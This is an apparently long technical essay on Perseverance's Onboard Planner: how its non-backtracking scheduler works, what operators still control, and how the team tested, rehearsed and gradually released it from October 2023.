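An engine burn should be easier to check than a plan. The activities in a plan can interfere with each other, whereas a few numbers define a burn, and a computer can simulate its effect before the engine fires. By this standard, operators had more reason to trust CAPSTONE's software with a burn than IPEX's software with a schedule.

But a burn is harder to reverse. When CASPER made a bad plan, operators could stop it and start again, losing some images. Switching off a manoeuvre planner after a burn does not restore the old orbit or the propellant, and correcting the orbit uses more propellant. On CogniSAT-6, the software's choice was easy to check in advance and almost harmless if wrong, so operators needed much less evidence before letting the software make it.

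NASA's Starling mission, a group of small satellites in low Earth orbit, tested onboard software that planned and executed manoeuvres. CAPSTONE's operators could have done the same, but they already had a working process on the ground and had to design at most one burn per revolution, so they had little to gain by risking the probe.

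## Perseverance: what the onboard planner may decide and what operators still fix

CAPSTONE's operators had little to gain from planning on board, but Mars rover teams knew they were losing time and energy without it. Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, had to do more each sol than its predecessor Curiosity because it also had to collect and store rock samples. For more than two and a half years it followed commands with fixed times, as every earlier Mars rover had. In October 2023, its operators began using software called the Onboard Planner. Operators still choose the activities, but the planner decides when the rover does them, when it sleeps and when it warms its motors. The planner can also skip an activity.

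### The master sequence

Under the older method, Master/Submaster, operators wrote a master sequence covering one or more sols. It woke the rover's computer, managed the heating and started a series of submasters, which ran the detailed sequences for each activity.

Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) give an example timeline in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*. The computer wakes at 11:42:03, and the rover begins observing distant targets at 11:54:30. At 13:05:38 a cleanup sequence stops any observations still running, and at 13:12:34 the drive begins. The rover takes pictures of its new location at 15:19:50, and the computer shuts down at 15:59:12.

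The observations in this example should take 53 minutes, but the master sequence allows 71, which leaves 18 minutes of margin. Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* that Curiosity's team added margin to every block of work because the time needed for pictures and drives depends on the light, the scene and the ground, which nobody can predict exactly.

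Operators checked on the ground that the times satisfied every constraint, but the master sequence contained only the times. It could not specify, for instance, that the last pictures had to follow the drive but could start at any time after it. The rover therefore could not work out which times were safe to change.

### What the margins cost

Each rover runs on a generator that produces a small, constant amount of electricity. Perseverance's computer alone uses more than the generator supplies, so the battery charges only while the rover sleeps. If an activity ends early and the rover has to stay awake until the next fixed time, it drains the battery without doing useful work.

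Activities on Curiosity finished 28 percent sooner than predicted on average, according to Parjan and Gaines in *In OBP We Trust*. At that rate, an activity scheduled for an hour takes about 43 minutes. The figure comes from a study of three campaigns covering 67 sols, mostly of driving and imaging. The study left out sampling campaigns, so the average for drilling may differ.

Cautious predictions also led operators to cut science from plans before sending them to the rover. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) cites a report from Curiosity's sol 1170. The predicted battery charge was too low for the plan, so the team dropped the disposal of a rock sample and shortened some weather observations.

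Operators could not simply cut the margins, because an activity that ran over could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that teams set durations long enough to keep this to fewer than one plan in 100. After such a failure, the team also had to work out where the plan had stopped before writing the next one.

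In interviews for *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016), some of Curiosity's operators suggested letting the rover add activities when it had spare resources.

JPL had considered onboard scheduling for rovers twice before. In 2007, researchers proposed putting CASPER, the planner from Earth Observing-1, on the older Mars Exploration Rovers, along with AEGIS, a program that picks targets for the instruments. The mission approved AEGIS but not CASPER. Curiosity's designers evaluated an onboard scheduler early in the project but did not adopt it. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) records both decisions but gives no reason for either.

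### From plan file to schedule

Perseverance's operators now send a plan file, which can list up to 100 activities, instead of a master sequence. Each entry names the sequence that carries out the activity and gives the activity's priority, expected duration, power use, permitted times and any other activities it depends on. In Connell and colleagues' example, the observations may take place between 11:30 and 13:30, the drive must come after them, and the last pictures must come after the drive.

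The scheduler on board takes the activities in order of priority. For each one, it goes through these steps:

1. It starts with the times at which operators allow the activity to run.
2. It removes any times that would break another constraint, such as those when a different activity is using the robotic arm.
3. In the time that remains, it looks for a start that also leaves room for the necessary heating and keeps the computer awake long enough. The battery must stay above its minimum and the total power draw below its maximum.
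4. If it finds a suitable start, it places the activity there. Otherwise it leaves the activity out. Either way, it moves on to the next one.

The scheduler does not backtrack. Unlike the planners on Deep Space 1 and Earth Observing-1, it never moves or removes an activity it has already placed in the same run, so it sometimes misses a solution. Suppose an important picture is possible at 10:00 or 14:00 and a less important one only at 10:00. The scheduler normally uses the earliest time available, so it places the important picture at 10:00 and has no place for the other, even though both would fit if the important one were at 14:00.

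Gaines calls heating by far the most complicated part of the planner. The rover's motors and some of its instruments must be warm before use, and warming them takes longer when the air is colder. Two activities that use the same motors can sometimes share one warm-up, so the energy an activity needs depends on when it runs and what else runs around the same time. To simplify the calculation, the scheduler treats temperatures as constant within each 10-minute block.

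Building a schedule also takes longer when there are more activities, so the scheduler considers only a limited number at once and takes more from the list as the rover completes earlier ones.

### Changing the schedule on Mars

A second program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule. It runs about once a second and checks whether the next activity is ready to start. If the rover is idle and a later activity is ready, the controller can start it early. If an activity is not ready at its scheduled time, perhaps because the motors are colder than predicted, the controller delays it. If the delay lasts too long, the controller vetoes the activity, and the scheduler has to look for another time.

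The controller can handle small changes by itself, which leaves the scheduler to deal with larger ones. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, list the events that make the scheduler run again:

- a new plan file takes effect
- the rover wakes up
- the controller vetoes an activity
- an activity fails, or the rover stops it before it is complete
- an activity ends much earlier or later than scheduled
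- a timer runs out, which happens hourly while the rover is awake

In flight, the scheduler has run between 5 and 55 times a sol, averaging about 16. A limit on how often it can run protects the other programs that share the processor.

The rover keeps working while the scheduler runs, so the start time of an activity scheduled for the present moment would have passed by the time the schedule was ready. The scheduler therefore may not schedule any new activity to start within a short period ahead, called the commit window. Activities already due in that period are committed, and the controller decides whether they are ready. CASPER's 40-minute limit on new goals served a similar purpose.

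The commit window has to be long enough for the scheduler's slowest runs, but many runs are quicker. JPL researchers built a model that predicted how long each run would take, so that the window could be shorter for easy problems. This helped, but the team decided the gain did not justify the extra code and testing, and kept a fixed-length window. When the scheduler finishes early, the controller can recover some of the lost time by starting activities sooner.

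### Why the team preferred a simple scheduler

Perseverance's processor runs at 133 megahertz and is shared by about 90 software tasks. In *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) estimated that the scheduler would run several thousand times slower on the rover than on a typical laptop. The designers left out backtracking, which would have added much more work, so they could aim for runs of less than 30 seconds, with 60 as a firm upper estimate. In the first year of use, a run took six seconds on average. The planner on Deep Space 1 had taken 50 to 90 minutes, on a slower processor.

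A scheduler that searched longer for a better schedule might also have wasted some of the time it was meant to save, because it would have needed a longer commit window, during which the rover could not start anything new. Giving the scheduler a larger share of the processor would have shortened its runs but delayed other work, including the software that steers the rover around obstacles. The team did give the scheduler priority over that navigation software, but only because the controller and the list of triggers kept runs infrequent.

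The simple design also let the team prove that the scheduler always finishes. Reich and Chien describe how the team showed that each part of the algorithm does a limited amount of work. One part had calculated heating times by repeated approximation, so the designers replaced it with a table lookup, which always takes the same time.

Simple Planner is the team's name for the whole planning system, including the tools on the ground. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as fixing the big inefficiencies and accepting that some resources would go unused. This was a sensible choice, since activities on Curiosity had finished more than a quarter sooner than predicted and even a crude scheduler could be expected to recover a lot of time on Perseverance.

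The planner's crudeness surprised some operators, who expected the rover to minimize its heating or its time awake. Hazelrig and colleagues report that about nine times in ten, activities start as early as operators allow, even when a later start would use less energy. The team trained operators to expect this and developed ground software to find energy-saving times within the windows operators have chosen.

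### What operators fix

Operators control the planner mainly through the entries in the plan file.

| Control | What operators set | What the planner can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The sequence of commands for each activity | Whether and when to start it |
| Execution window | The earliest and latest start | The exact start |
| Cutoff time | The time by which the activity must end | How far it may overrun before then |
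| Priority | The order in which the scheduler considers activities | Which activities to leave out if they do not all fit |
| Dependencies | Which activities must come first, and whether they must succeed | The order of activities that do not depend on each other |
| Battery limits | The lowest charge at any time and the charge to leave for the next plan | When to sleep, wake and heat |

Operators can make an execution window several hours long or reduce it to a single start time, which leaves the planner no choice about when to start the activity. They can also mark an activity as optional, so it runs only if there is enough time and energy. When the team introduced the system to Perseverance's scientists, it told them, "YOU control the content (as always)" (Waldram, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*).

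Operators have to word dependencies carefully, because a poorly worded one can let one failure disrupt the whole plan. Suppose a drive follows a set of pictures. Operators can require the pictures to succeed, in which case the planner drops the drive if the camera fails. Or they can require only that the pictures have finished, successfully or not. But if the planner never managed to schedule the pictures, the drive would never start. Operators can therefore choose a third condition, that the pictures have either finished or not been scheduled, which keeps the activities in order without letting a missing one block the rest.

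Some hardware does not tolerate flexible timing. Switching the heater on the sample-handling arm puts extra load on the arm, which could make its force readings inaccurate, trigger fault protection or damage the hardware. Operators therefore have to keep the rover awake through several activities in a row, when the planner might otherwise let it sleep. The SHERLOC spectrometer has a narrow range of safe temperatures, so its heating cannot vary much either.

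The planner also has no control over radio contacts. Unlike CASPER, it cannot delete them and can only look up their times and plan around them. Its requests to shut down the computer go to the same program that handles shutdown commands from the ground. That program checks that the rover will not sleep through a contact.

The planner starts sequences that people have written, rather than sending individual commands to motors or instruments. The commands in those sequences pass through the same checks that guard against human mistakes. Fault protection still monitors temperatures, power draw and the battery, and the team added monitors for errors in the plan.

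### Capabilities left switched off

The planner's developers built more than the operators use. Waldram lists six capabilities that the mission has not switched on and does not intend to:

- **Switch groups:** operators supply several versions of an activity, and the planner chooses a more demanding one if there are resources to spare.
- **Expanding activities:** an activity such as a drive continues until it reaches a limit on time or energy.
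- **Preferred times:** the planner aims for a particular start within the execution window, rather than the earliest.
- **Pausing for radio contact:** the rover interrupts an activity for a contact with an orbiter and resumes it afterwards.
- **Complex dependencies:** an activity waits for an elaborate combination of conditions on other activities.
- **Data volume:** the planner takes account of how much data the activities will produce.

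The reasons differed, but in each case the team judged that the feature would not help operations enough to justify the work of testing it and preparing tools and procedures for it. Moffi and colleagues say the data check would not have saved enough. Hazelrig and colleagues ranked the planner's features by how much time, energy and science they would gain. Automatic sleeping and waking came first, followed by heating and the adjustment of start times. Every feature on Waldram's list that appears in the ranking placed eighth or lower.

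Perseverance can still make longer drives without the general feature for expanding activities. Operators allow a drive to start early and set a time of day by which it must stop. If earlier work finishes ahead of schedule, the rover has more time to drive before the cutoff. The drive's own sequence can end it sooner if the battery runs too low.

### An illustrative morning on Mars

This invented example uses the rules above. Operators want Perseverance to take some pictures and then drive for an hour. They would also like a 20-minute sky observation if the battery allows. They reserve 10:00 to 11:00 for the pictures, but the rover finishes them at 10:35. The drive motors are warm at 10:40.

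With a master sequence, the rover has to wait for the drive's fixed start at 11:00. It sits awake and idle for 25 minutes, and its heaters keep the motors warm for the last 20. The drive ends at 12:00, but the computer stays on until 12:30 because the master sequence reserved 90 minutes for the drive. The observation is not in the plan because the predicted energy was too low to include it.

With the Onboard Planner, operators allow the drive to start at any time from 10:30 to 11:30. When the pictures end, the scheduler makes a new schedule. The controller keeps checking the motors and starts the drive as soon as they are warm, at 10:40. When the drive ends at 11:40, the battery has enough charge for the observation, which runs until 12:00. The rover then goes to sleep. If the charge had been too low, the rover would have gone to sleep at 11:40.

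Now suppose the pictures take until 11:15 instead. With the master sequence, the cleanup runs at 11:00 and the remaining pictures are lost, but the drive starts on time. With the Onboard Planner, operators have set a cutoff of 11:20 for the pictures in the plan file, so the planner lets them finish and delays the drive until 11:15. Keeping the motors warm and the computer awake for longer uses up the energy for the observation, so the planner leaves it out.

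| | Fixed times, pictures end early | Onboard Planner, pictures end early | Fixed times, pictures overrun | Onboard Planner, pictures overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 10:00–10:35 | 10:00–10:35 | 10:00–11:00, incomplete | 10:00–11:15 |
| Drive | 11:00–12:00 | 10:40–11:40 | 11:00–12:00 | 11:15–12:15 |
| Observation | Not in the plan | 11:40–12:00 | Not in the plan | Left out |
| Sleep | 12:30 | 12:00 | 12:30 | 12:15 |

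If the rover were still taking pictures at 11:20, the controller would stop the imaging. The drive would then go ahead if operators had written its dependency to require only that the imaging had finished, but not if they had required it to succeed.

### How operators preview a plan

Operators enter the activities and their constraints in a planning tool called COCPIT. A ground scheduler, Copilot, then produces a predicted schedule. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) explains that Copilot uses the same core algorithm as the scheduler on the rover. The ground computers could easily run a better algorithm, but it would give a misleading preview of the rover's schedule. Operators had used Copilot since landing to add sleep and heating to plans with fixed times, so they already knew how it behaved by the time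 the rover started making its own schedules.

Next, a simulator called SSim tests the plan file. SSim contains parts of the flight software and starts from the rover's latest telemetry. It makes a first schedule, simulates the activities and reschedules when necessary, then produces the same kinds of records the rover would send back. But it uses predicted temperatures and battery levels where the rover uses measurements, and its simulated activities do not take exactly as long as the real ones, so it can reschedule at different times from the rover.

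The team first intended to simulate many possible versions of each sol and prevent the bad ones, an approach Hazelrig and colleagues call "Simulate the Multiverse". JPL researchers had built a prototype that ran a plan many times with varying durations to show the range of results. Operators instead simulate the most likely version, approve the plan file, send it and deal with problems if they occur. Castano and colleagues recommended simulating a wider range of outcomes.

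Hazelrig and colleagues argue that one simulation is generally enough because the constraints leave few ways a sol can unfold. Most cameras work only in daylight, for example, and instruments that share the mast or the arm often cannot run together. The order of some activities may change, but the rover will not drill a rock when the team expected it to drive. This argument is good for the main events of a sol but weaker for details such as heating, where small differences in temperature can push an activity out of its window.

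The team can make a plan less sensitive to such differences. If the rover is colder than predicted, the warm-up may take so long that an activity misses its latest allowed start time. Adding a dummy activity to the plan can make the rover wake and start heating earlier, which leaves some spare time.

Operators also know that the preview underestimates the rover's available energy, so they leave optional activities out of the ground calculation of battery charge. This lets them send up more work than the predicted energy would allow. The planner skips an optional activity if there is too little energy, but usually there is enough. In March 2025, the team was still using three models of the rover's power that did not fully agree.

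The people who approve a plan therefore review its inputs and one predicted schedule. The rover then makes about 16 schedules a sol on average, which the reviewers see only after it sends back its records.

### Finding out why an activity did not fit

If Copilot leaves an activity out of the predicted schedule, operators usually want to change the plan before sending it. A tool called Crosscheck helps them find out why it was left out. Agrawal and colleagues describe how Crosscheck first looks for the earliest point in the priority order at which the activity no longer fits, halving the list it has to search with each try. If the activity is sixteenth in priority, Crosscheck tries scheduling it after only the first eight. If it fits there, the obstacle must be later in the list, and Crosscheck tries again halfway through the rest.

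Crosscheck then looks for the constraints that conflict. It calculates the times each constraint allows and checks whether any single constraint rules out every time. If none does, it checks every pair, then every group of three, and so on. In realistic plans, it never had to go beyond three. For example, an activity might not be allowed to run during a radio contact that covers its entire execution window, in which case operators can widen the window. Another activity might require the drill to be stowed when nothing earlier in the plan stows it.

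If the problem is energy, operators can click on a time to see what has used the most by then. In one example, warming the drive motors took about 232 watt-hours and warming the arm about 162, while the activities themselves took very little. Moving the drive to a warmer part of the day might save enough energy for the missing activity. Crosscheck shows which constraints conflict, and operators decide which one to change.

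Operators need similar help after the plan has run, because the predicted schedule is no longer a reliable record of the sol. Ground software uses the rover's telemetry to make a copy of the plan with the actual times, and a dashboard shows how the schedule changed during the day. To investigate a decision, engineers can rerun the scheduler on the ground from the conditions the rover recorded and follow each of the scheduler's steps.

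## Perseverance: tests and rehearsals before the planner took control

Perseverance's team hoped to start using the Onboard Planner within 90 days of landing, but it took more than two and a half years. According to Moffi and colleagues, the mission paused work on the planning system in April 2020, ten months before the rover landed, and resumed it in May 2022. The software testers had already started in October 2021, and they did most of their work on the first release in spring 2022. Meanwhile, operators kept sending plans with fixed times, and those plans gave the testers realistic cases.

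### Five hundred sols of fixed-time plans

According to Reich and Chien, the testers could draw on about 500 sols of experience. This included plans for driving, sampling, observing from a distance and studying rocks up close. Telemetry showed how long the activities had taken, how cold the hardware had been and how much charge the battery had held.

The testers adapted plans from sols 100 to 600 so that the planner could run them in simulation. One set came from sols 385 to 410, when the rover was driving quickly in the Rapid Traverse campaign. According to Parjan and Gaines, the testers used telemetry from this period to estimate how the planner would have changed driving distances and energy use.

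By 2022, the team had records of how long drives took and how cold motors got, so it dropped a formal Monte Carlo campaign, in which a computer runs a plan many times under randomly chosen conditions. Reich and Chien write that such a campaign would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing.

Still, 500 sols is only about three-quarters of a Martian year, and real records contain only the combinations of events that happened. They might not include a cold morning, a low battery and a failed activity together, for example. Random tests can easily produce such combinations.

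The old plans also contained the margins and cuts made under the old method. Rerunning them could show whether the planner handled the mission's ordinary work, but not what operators would ask for once they could give the rover wide execution windows and optional activities.

### What the designers could work out on paper

The designers could answer some questions without running a plan. They had already proved that the scheduler always finishes, and they also derived a formula for how much work one run could involve. Its fastest-growing term depends on the number of activities, *n*, and the number of preheats, *p*, which are the warm-ups that activities need. In simplified form, the term is:

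(8 + 128(1 + *p*)³) × *n*³

Doubling the number of activities makes this term eight times larger. Going from no preheats to one makes it about seven and a half times larger. According to the analysis, projecting resources such as battery charge takes more computation than any other step, and a faster but more complicated method exists. Separately, the team compared three ways of scheduling around the battery's limits before choosing one.

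The designers considered how much testing each option would need as well as its speed, which is partly why they kept the commit window fixed and left some features switched off.

The proof showed that the scheduler would always stop; one that never stopped would be a serious hazard on a shared processor. The proof did not show that the schedule would be safe or that the scheduler's tables of heating times were correct.

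### The software tests

The planner revised its schedule so often that a sol could unfold in far more ways than the team could test. The Earth Observing-1 and IPEX teams had handled this problem mainly by varying whole scenarios. Reich and Chien considered that insufficient for Perseverance, a more complex vehicle in more variable surroundings.

The testers instead divided the planner's work into capabilities, such as heating, sleeping or switching from one plan to the next, and tested each one against written requirements. They used the adapted Mars plans as a second check on how the capabilities worked together. For the first release, they covered 154 requirements in 32 groups of tests called verification activities. Each group went through the same steps:

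1. The testers and programmers reviewed the proposed tests and discussed whether they covered the requirements.
2. A tester wrote the plan files and set up the conditions, for example by supplying a false temperature.
3. The tester tried the cases on a simple simulator and corrected any mistakes in the tests themselves.
4. The tester ran all the cases on a more realistic testbed and searched the warnings and telemetry for anything unexpected.
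5. The leaders of the test team reviewed the results. Once they approved them, the tests counted as evidence that the software met the requirements.

The team had four testbeds, each more realistic than the one before.

| Testbed | What was real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner software | Developing tests quickly |
| Workstation Testset | All the flight software | Most of the formal tests |
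| Mission System Testbed | The flight software and the rover's computers | Speed, and heating while the rover sleeps |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover | Rehearsals with real driving and imaging |

The Workstation Testset ran six to eight times faster than real time, which mattered because a single test case could cover several sols. Several people could use it at once. The team also automated the testing, so a tester could start a whole verification activity and leave it to run.

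During the campaign, the team found and resolved 57 anomalies. Reich and Chien later reported slightly different totals of 35 verification activities, 182 test cases, 139 requirements and 59 problem reports. They do not explain why their number of requirements is lower.

The tests also led the team to add a feature to the first release that it had planned to postpone. The feature lets the scheduler consider a few activities at a time from a longer list, and the team added it after tests of the whole system showed that plans for several sols needed more activities than expected. In one test, the plan file held 20 activities and the limit was ten. The first schedule included the ten with the highest priority, and later schedules added the rest in two groups of five.

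### A failed activity, step by step

The testers tried many ways of disrupting the dependencies between activities. One test used five activities, A to E. A and B could start without waiting. C required A to have succeeded and B to have finished. D required C to have either finished or not been scheduled, and E required the same of D.

The first schedule included C because the scheduler predicted that A would succeed. While the plan was running, the tester sent a command that made A fail. The scheduler then left C out of a new schedule because one of C's two conditions could no longer be met. D could still go ahead because C was now "not scheduled", and E followed D.

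With a stricter condition on D, one failure would have prevented two more activities. The driving team intended to use the same combination of conditions in its plans.

Another test covered a mistake in the plan file, a reference to an activity, X, that did not exist. Activity B could start if activity A had succeeded or if X had not been scheduled. Under the requirements, any condition on an unknown activity counted as false, though a programmer might reasonably have treated X as "not scheduled" and let B start. The tester made A fail after the planner had committed to B, to check that the rule also worked at the last moment.

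These tests are strong evidence about the planner's logic, because each condition is either true or false and a tester can work out the right answer beforehand. They do not show whether operators chose the right condition, because the planner will correctly follow a wrong one too.

### Why heating was harder

Several of the critical anomalies involved heating, where the right answer was much less clear. When the planner warms a motor before a drive, it looks up the target temperature and heating time in tables, then adjusts to the temperature it measures. If the rover goes to sleep during the warm-up, the main computer hands control of the heater to a separate electronics unit and takes it back afterwards. The planner may also make a new schedule during the warm-up. By then the sensor may read warm, but nobody knows how far the heat has spread into the rest of the hardware.

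Planning is further complicated when two activities share a warm-up and one of them then moves or drops out. The time of day also matters, because it is sometimes too cold to warm a device enough and at other times the device needs no heating. Hazelrig and colleagues add that the developers had to use many workarounds because of the existing hardware and flight software, which reduced the planner's margins and sometimes made them negative. The rover occasionally seemed to be breaking the laws of physics because operators could not see these workarounds.

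To test all this in software, the testers fed the simulated sensors false temperatures that imitated the daily temperature cycle and a device heating up. They also altered the heating tables to provoke particular decisions, and marked devices as faulty. For equipment that stays on while the rover sleeps, they used the testbed with real rover computers.

The tests used temperatures taken from engineers' curves. They could show whether the planner reacted properly to a given temperature, but not whether the curves matched how a real motor would warm up on Mars.

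For each anomaly, the team decided whether to change the code or have operators work around the problem, for instance with a new flight rule. After a code change, the tester repeated the case that had exposed the fault, and the team reran a large part of the test program on the next software release, much of it by hand. A flight rule avoided this retesting and left the tested code unchanged. Deep Space 1's change board had made the same choice when it left known bugs in the code and restricted the scenario instead.

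A flight rule protects the rover only if people follow it. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, Perseverance had about 800 flight rules around the time of landing, and software checked only about 60 of them. Each new rule could add to what operators had to remember on a busy planning day. Parjan and Gaines do not report how many of the 57 anomalies led to a rule, so it is hard to tell how much of the planner's safety depended on operators rather than code.

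### A twin rover, then Mars

NASA keeps OPTIMISM, a full-size twin of Perseverance, on Earth. The twin drives over slopes, drills boulders and stores the samples in tubes, according to Tech Briefs' *Earthly Twin Offers Test Bed for NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover*. From 12 to 14 July 2022, the team used it to rehearse planning with the Onboard Planner. Operators wrote a plan, checked it in simulation, ran it on the twin and examined the telemetry. Waldram notes that the rehearsal focused on observations from a distance and included little advance planning.

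A second rehearsal, from 14 to 17 November, was closer to ordinary operations. The team started with the plan for the coming sols, worked down to a single sol, and held another planning session after the results came in. The twin also made its first drive under the planner's control, finding its own way around obstacles.

These rehearsals tested the planner with real motors and a real battery, and with people who had to get a plan file through all the ground tools. The rehearsals could not reproduce the thin, cold Martian air that made heating difficult.

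Between May and July 2023, the team tested the planner on Perseverance itself in three trials called First-Time Activities. In the first, the planner had control for about 30 minutes and ran only dummy activities, which moved no hardware. It made a schedule, started activities early and late, and stopped some that ran too long. The team also deactivated the plan, a necessary step in taking back control.

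The second trial still used dummy activities but added radio contacts, shutdowns and wake-ups. The planner also had to warm some hardware while the rover was awake and while it slept. In the third trial, the planner controlled the rover for an entire sol of real engineering and science work.

All three trials succeeded. Waldram describes their main purpose as confirming that the software worked on the real rover and that the testbed results applied to flight. The order of the trials limited the risk because the planner ran and stopped a plan before it had to wake the rover, and woke the rover before it controlled any real work.

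The three trials were weak evidence of reliability, and they did not test the daily routine. Specialists had prepared the plans well in advance and fitted them into the old planning process, whereas the regular team would have to write a new plan within hours.

The final rehearsal on the twin, from 2 to 14 August 2023, filled this gap. The team used realistic schedules, staffing, facilities and procedures, and planned each sol using the previous sol's telemetry. Mars rover teams had rarely, if ever, attempted such a rehearsal while operating a rover on Mars, and staff had to do the rehearsal planning on days when they were not planning for Perseverance.

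Waldram lists 19 objectives. The team fully met 18 and partly met the other, which was to keep hardware heated while one plan ended and the next began. The rehearsal showed that the rover could switch from one onboard plan to another and warm its hardware while asleep. On 25 August, the mission adopted constraint-based planning on the ground, six weeks before the planner took over on Mars.

### Preparing the operators and reassuring the scientists

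Moffi and colleagues report a concern that the planner, a new and fashionable system, would harm the science because staff would spend their time investigating its odd behavior instead of studying Mars. Some people also doubted that operators would ever use it to collect rock samples, a task they considered too complex and risky.

From February to May 2023, the developers met the instrument teams every week. They worked through how each team would specify its observations and checked that flexible timing would still deliver the science the team wanted. Waldram summarizes what the developers told the scientists:

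- Scientists would keep control of their activities, including when these were allowed to run.
- The new system would not make the science worse, and might give them more of what they wanted.
- The change was worth the effort because it saved power, which would become more important as the rover's generator weakened.

The developers could support the first promise by pointing to the design, but the second was a prediction. By October 2023, the planner had controlled one full sol of real work on Mars, far too little to judge its effect on the science.

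In July, the team ran a course called Flight School, with seven sessions and more than ten hours of material on planning, checking telemetry and handling anomalies. More than 150 staff had completed it before the planner entered operation, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025).

Operators also practiced in tabletop exercises from April to September, using the ground planning tools without running the flight software. They began by writing constraints for three types of plan. In June, they prepared a three-sol plan that used most of the instruments. On 10 August, they practiced switching from the planner to fixed-time sequences and back, and in September they planned a sol of sampling. The exercises could expose a confusing procedure or an unclear division of work, but not a fault on the rover.

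The team also created a temporary role, the Onboard Planner chair, so a specialist would be present both when operators wrote a plan and when they examined the results. The job resembled the autonomy engineer role that JPL researchers had tried out in their imaginary tour of Neptune.

Hazelrig and colleagues found that a seminar was enough to teach simple ideas, but that harder ones also needed better tools. Lead operators took longer to trust the scheduler because they had to see for themselves how it behaved. When the planner entered service, the team rated it as riskier than the old method despite this preparation, because the old method had been used for decades.

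### Testing or proof

While the software tests were under way, Chien (2022) asked in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* whether engineers should rely so heavily on testing. He cited estimates that, after testing, the Space Shuttle's flight software still had about 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code, and that software in a broad survey had 1.4.

Gaines puts the planner at about 45,000 lines of code. At the shuttle's defect rate, it would have entered service with four or five defects, and at the survey's rate with 63. These estimates are rough because nobody knows which rate applies, but they make it unlikely that the 57 anomalies were the last.

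Chien argues that the problem gets worse as software makes more decisions, because the number of cases to test grows very quickly. Design and code reviews also scale poorly because they take a lot of experts' time. Formal methods, which use mathematics or exhaustive search to prove that software has a given property, may therefore offer the best chance of reliable autonomy. Yet most of the projects he surveys used little beyond static analyzers, programs that look for likely errors in code without running it.

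He gives four reasons. Engineers have to describe precisely the software and the property they want to prove, and a mistake in the description undermines the proof. Spacecraft are hard to describe this way because their planners deal with geometry, clocks and continuous quantities such as battery charge together. There are often too many possible states to search completely. Finally, the work takes rare expertise. On Curiosity, world-class specialists used a model checker to look for timing errors between tasks in critical code.

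Chien lists static analyzers as the formal part of the work on Perseverance's planner. Parjan and Gaines say the developers of the rover's flight software also used model checking, but do not report a result for the planner.

In *Formal Guarantees for Autonomous Operation of Human Spacecraft* (2023), Julia Badger of NASA's Johnson Space Center gives formal methods a much larger role in the control software for Gateway, the planned lunar space station. The paper describes contracts between the parts of the system, in which each part guarantees certain behavior as long as certain assumptions hold. For example, a power controller might guarantee a steady voltage if demand stays below a limit, and the other controllers might guarantee to keep demand below it. Engineers can then check each part separately and confirm that the guarantees satisfy the assumptions.

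This would shrink the search, whose size is one of Chien's main objections. The description would still have to be correct, because a contract with the wrong limit would pass the check. Badger's 2023 talk also covered plans for the analysis rather than results. *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems* (Badger, 2026) still calls autonomous control of complex, safety-critical spacecraft a significant technology gap.

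Chien and Badger both expect formal methods to be important, but in practice they disagree about how much a mission can use them now. Gateway's designers could include contracts in a new control system from the start. Perseverance's planner had to fit into flight software that came largely from Curiosity, and writing contracts for all its connections to that software would have been a large job.

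A smaller effort might still have been worthwhile. A model checker could have tried every combination of success, failure and omission for a handful of dependent activities, whereas the testers tried selected cases. It would have helped less with heating, because a proof that assumed the wrong warm-up time would also be wrong. The strongest case for using one is to check the messages between the scheduler and the plan controller, which run as separate tasks, because an error in the timing of such signals had caused the deadlock on Deep Space 1.

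## Perseverance: gradual release and the flight record since October 2023

The Onboard Planner took control of Perseverance on 5 October 2023, the mission's 934th sol, and operators expanded what it was allowed to do in stages. In the first release, it could start activities early or late but had to keep them in order. The second release, in spring 2024, let it change the order, extend drives and run optional activities when there was energy to spare.

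### The first release: flexible times in a fixed order

Waldram compares the schedule under the first release to an accordion. When an activity ended early, the later ones started sooner and the schedule got shorter. The rover spent most of the saved time asleep, which left more charge in the battery for later sols.

Software on the ground imposed many of the limits by automatically adding constraints to every early plan, according to Connell and colleagues. Some kept the activities in order and reduced how many could run at once, and others limited how far each activity could move. Connell and colleagues considered the extra programming worthwhile because it helped build trust. The constraints also let the team put the basic functions into service while testers were still working on the second release.

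The ground software also handled scientists' observing times conservatively. If several time windows applied to an activity, the software at first allowed only the times common to all of them. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, the team feared that breaking a promise to the scientists would make them lose trust in the planner. The rule was stricter than the scientists wanted, and they accepted a looser one that should still work 99 percent of the time.

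For about six months, the engineer serving as Onboard Planner chair helped operators check each plan file and afterwards produced the record of what the rover had done. Other engineers gradually took over these duties. Shreya Parjan, who had tested the planner's software, was one of those who served as chair. The early flight record therefore partly reflects the work of specialists who knew the software unusually well.

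The team had also set criteria for considering a return to fixed-time sequences. Most of the criteria Hazelrig and colleagues list concern the people on the ground. A 10-hour planning shift was acceptable on the first day, but the team would reconsider if several single-sol plans in a row took 8 to 8.5 hours. It would also reconsider if a flaw in the simulator left commands unchecked, or if operators needed too many workarounds. To judge the workarounds, the team proposed multiplying the complexity of each one by its duration and adding the results for each role.

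The list has one criterion for the rover itself: the team would probably go back "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly". Heating had caused several of the most serious problems in testing.

### Lifting the restrictions

Waldram attributes trust in the planner to three developments: operators got used to writing constraints, developers confirmed that the ground tools encoded those constraints correctly, and the mission saved time and energy. Lifting the first release's restrictions then became the team's highest priority for the system, apart from critical fixes. The criteria for going back included specific shift lengths, but Waldram mentions no comparable threshold for going forward, such as a number of sols without a failure.

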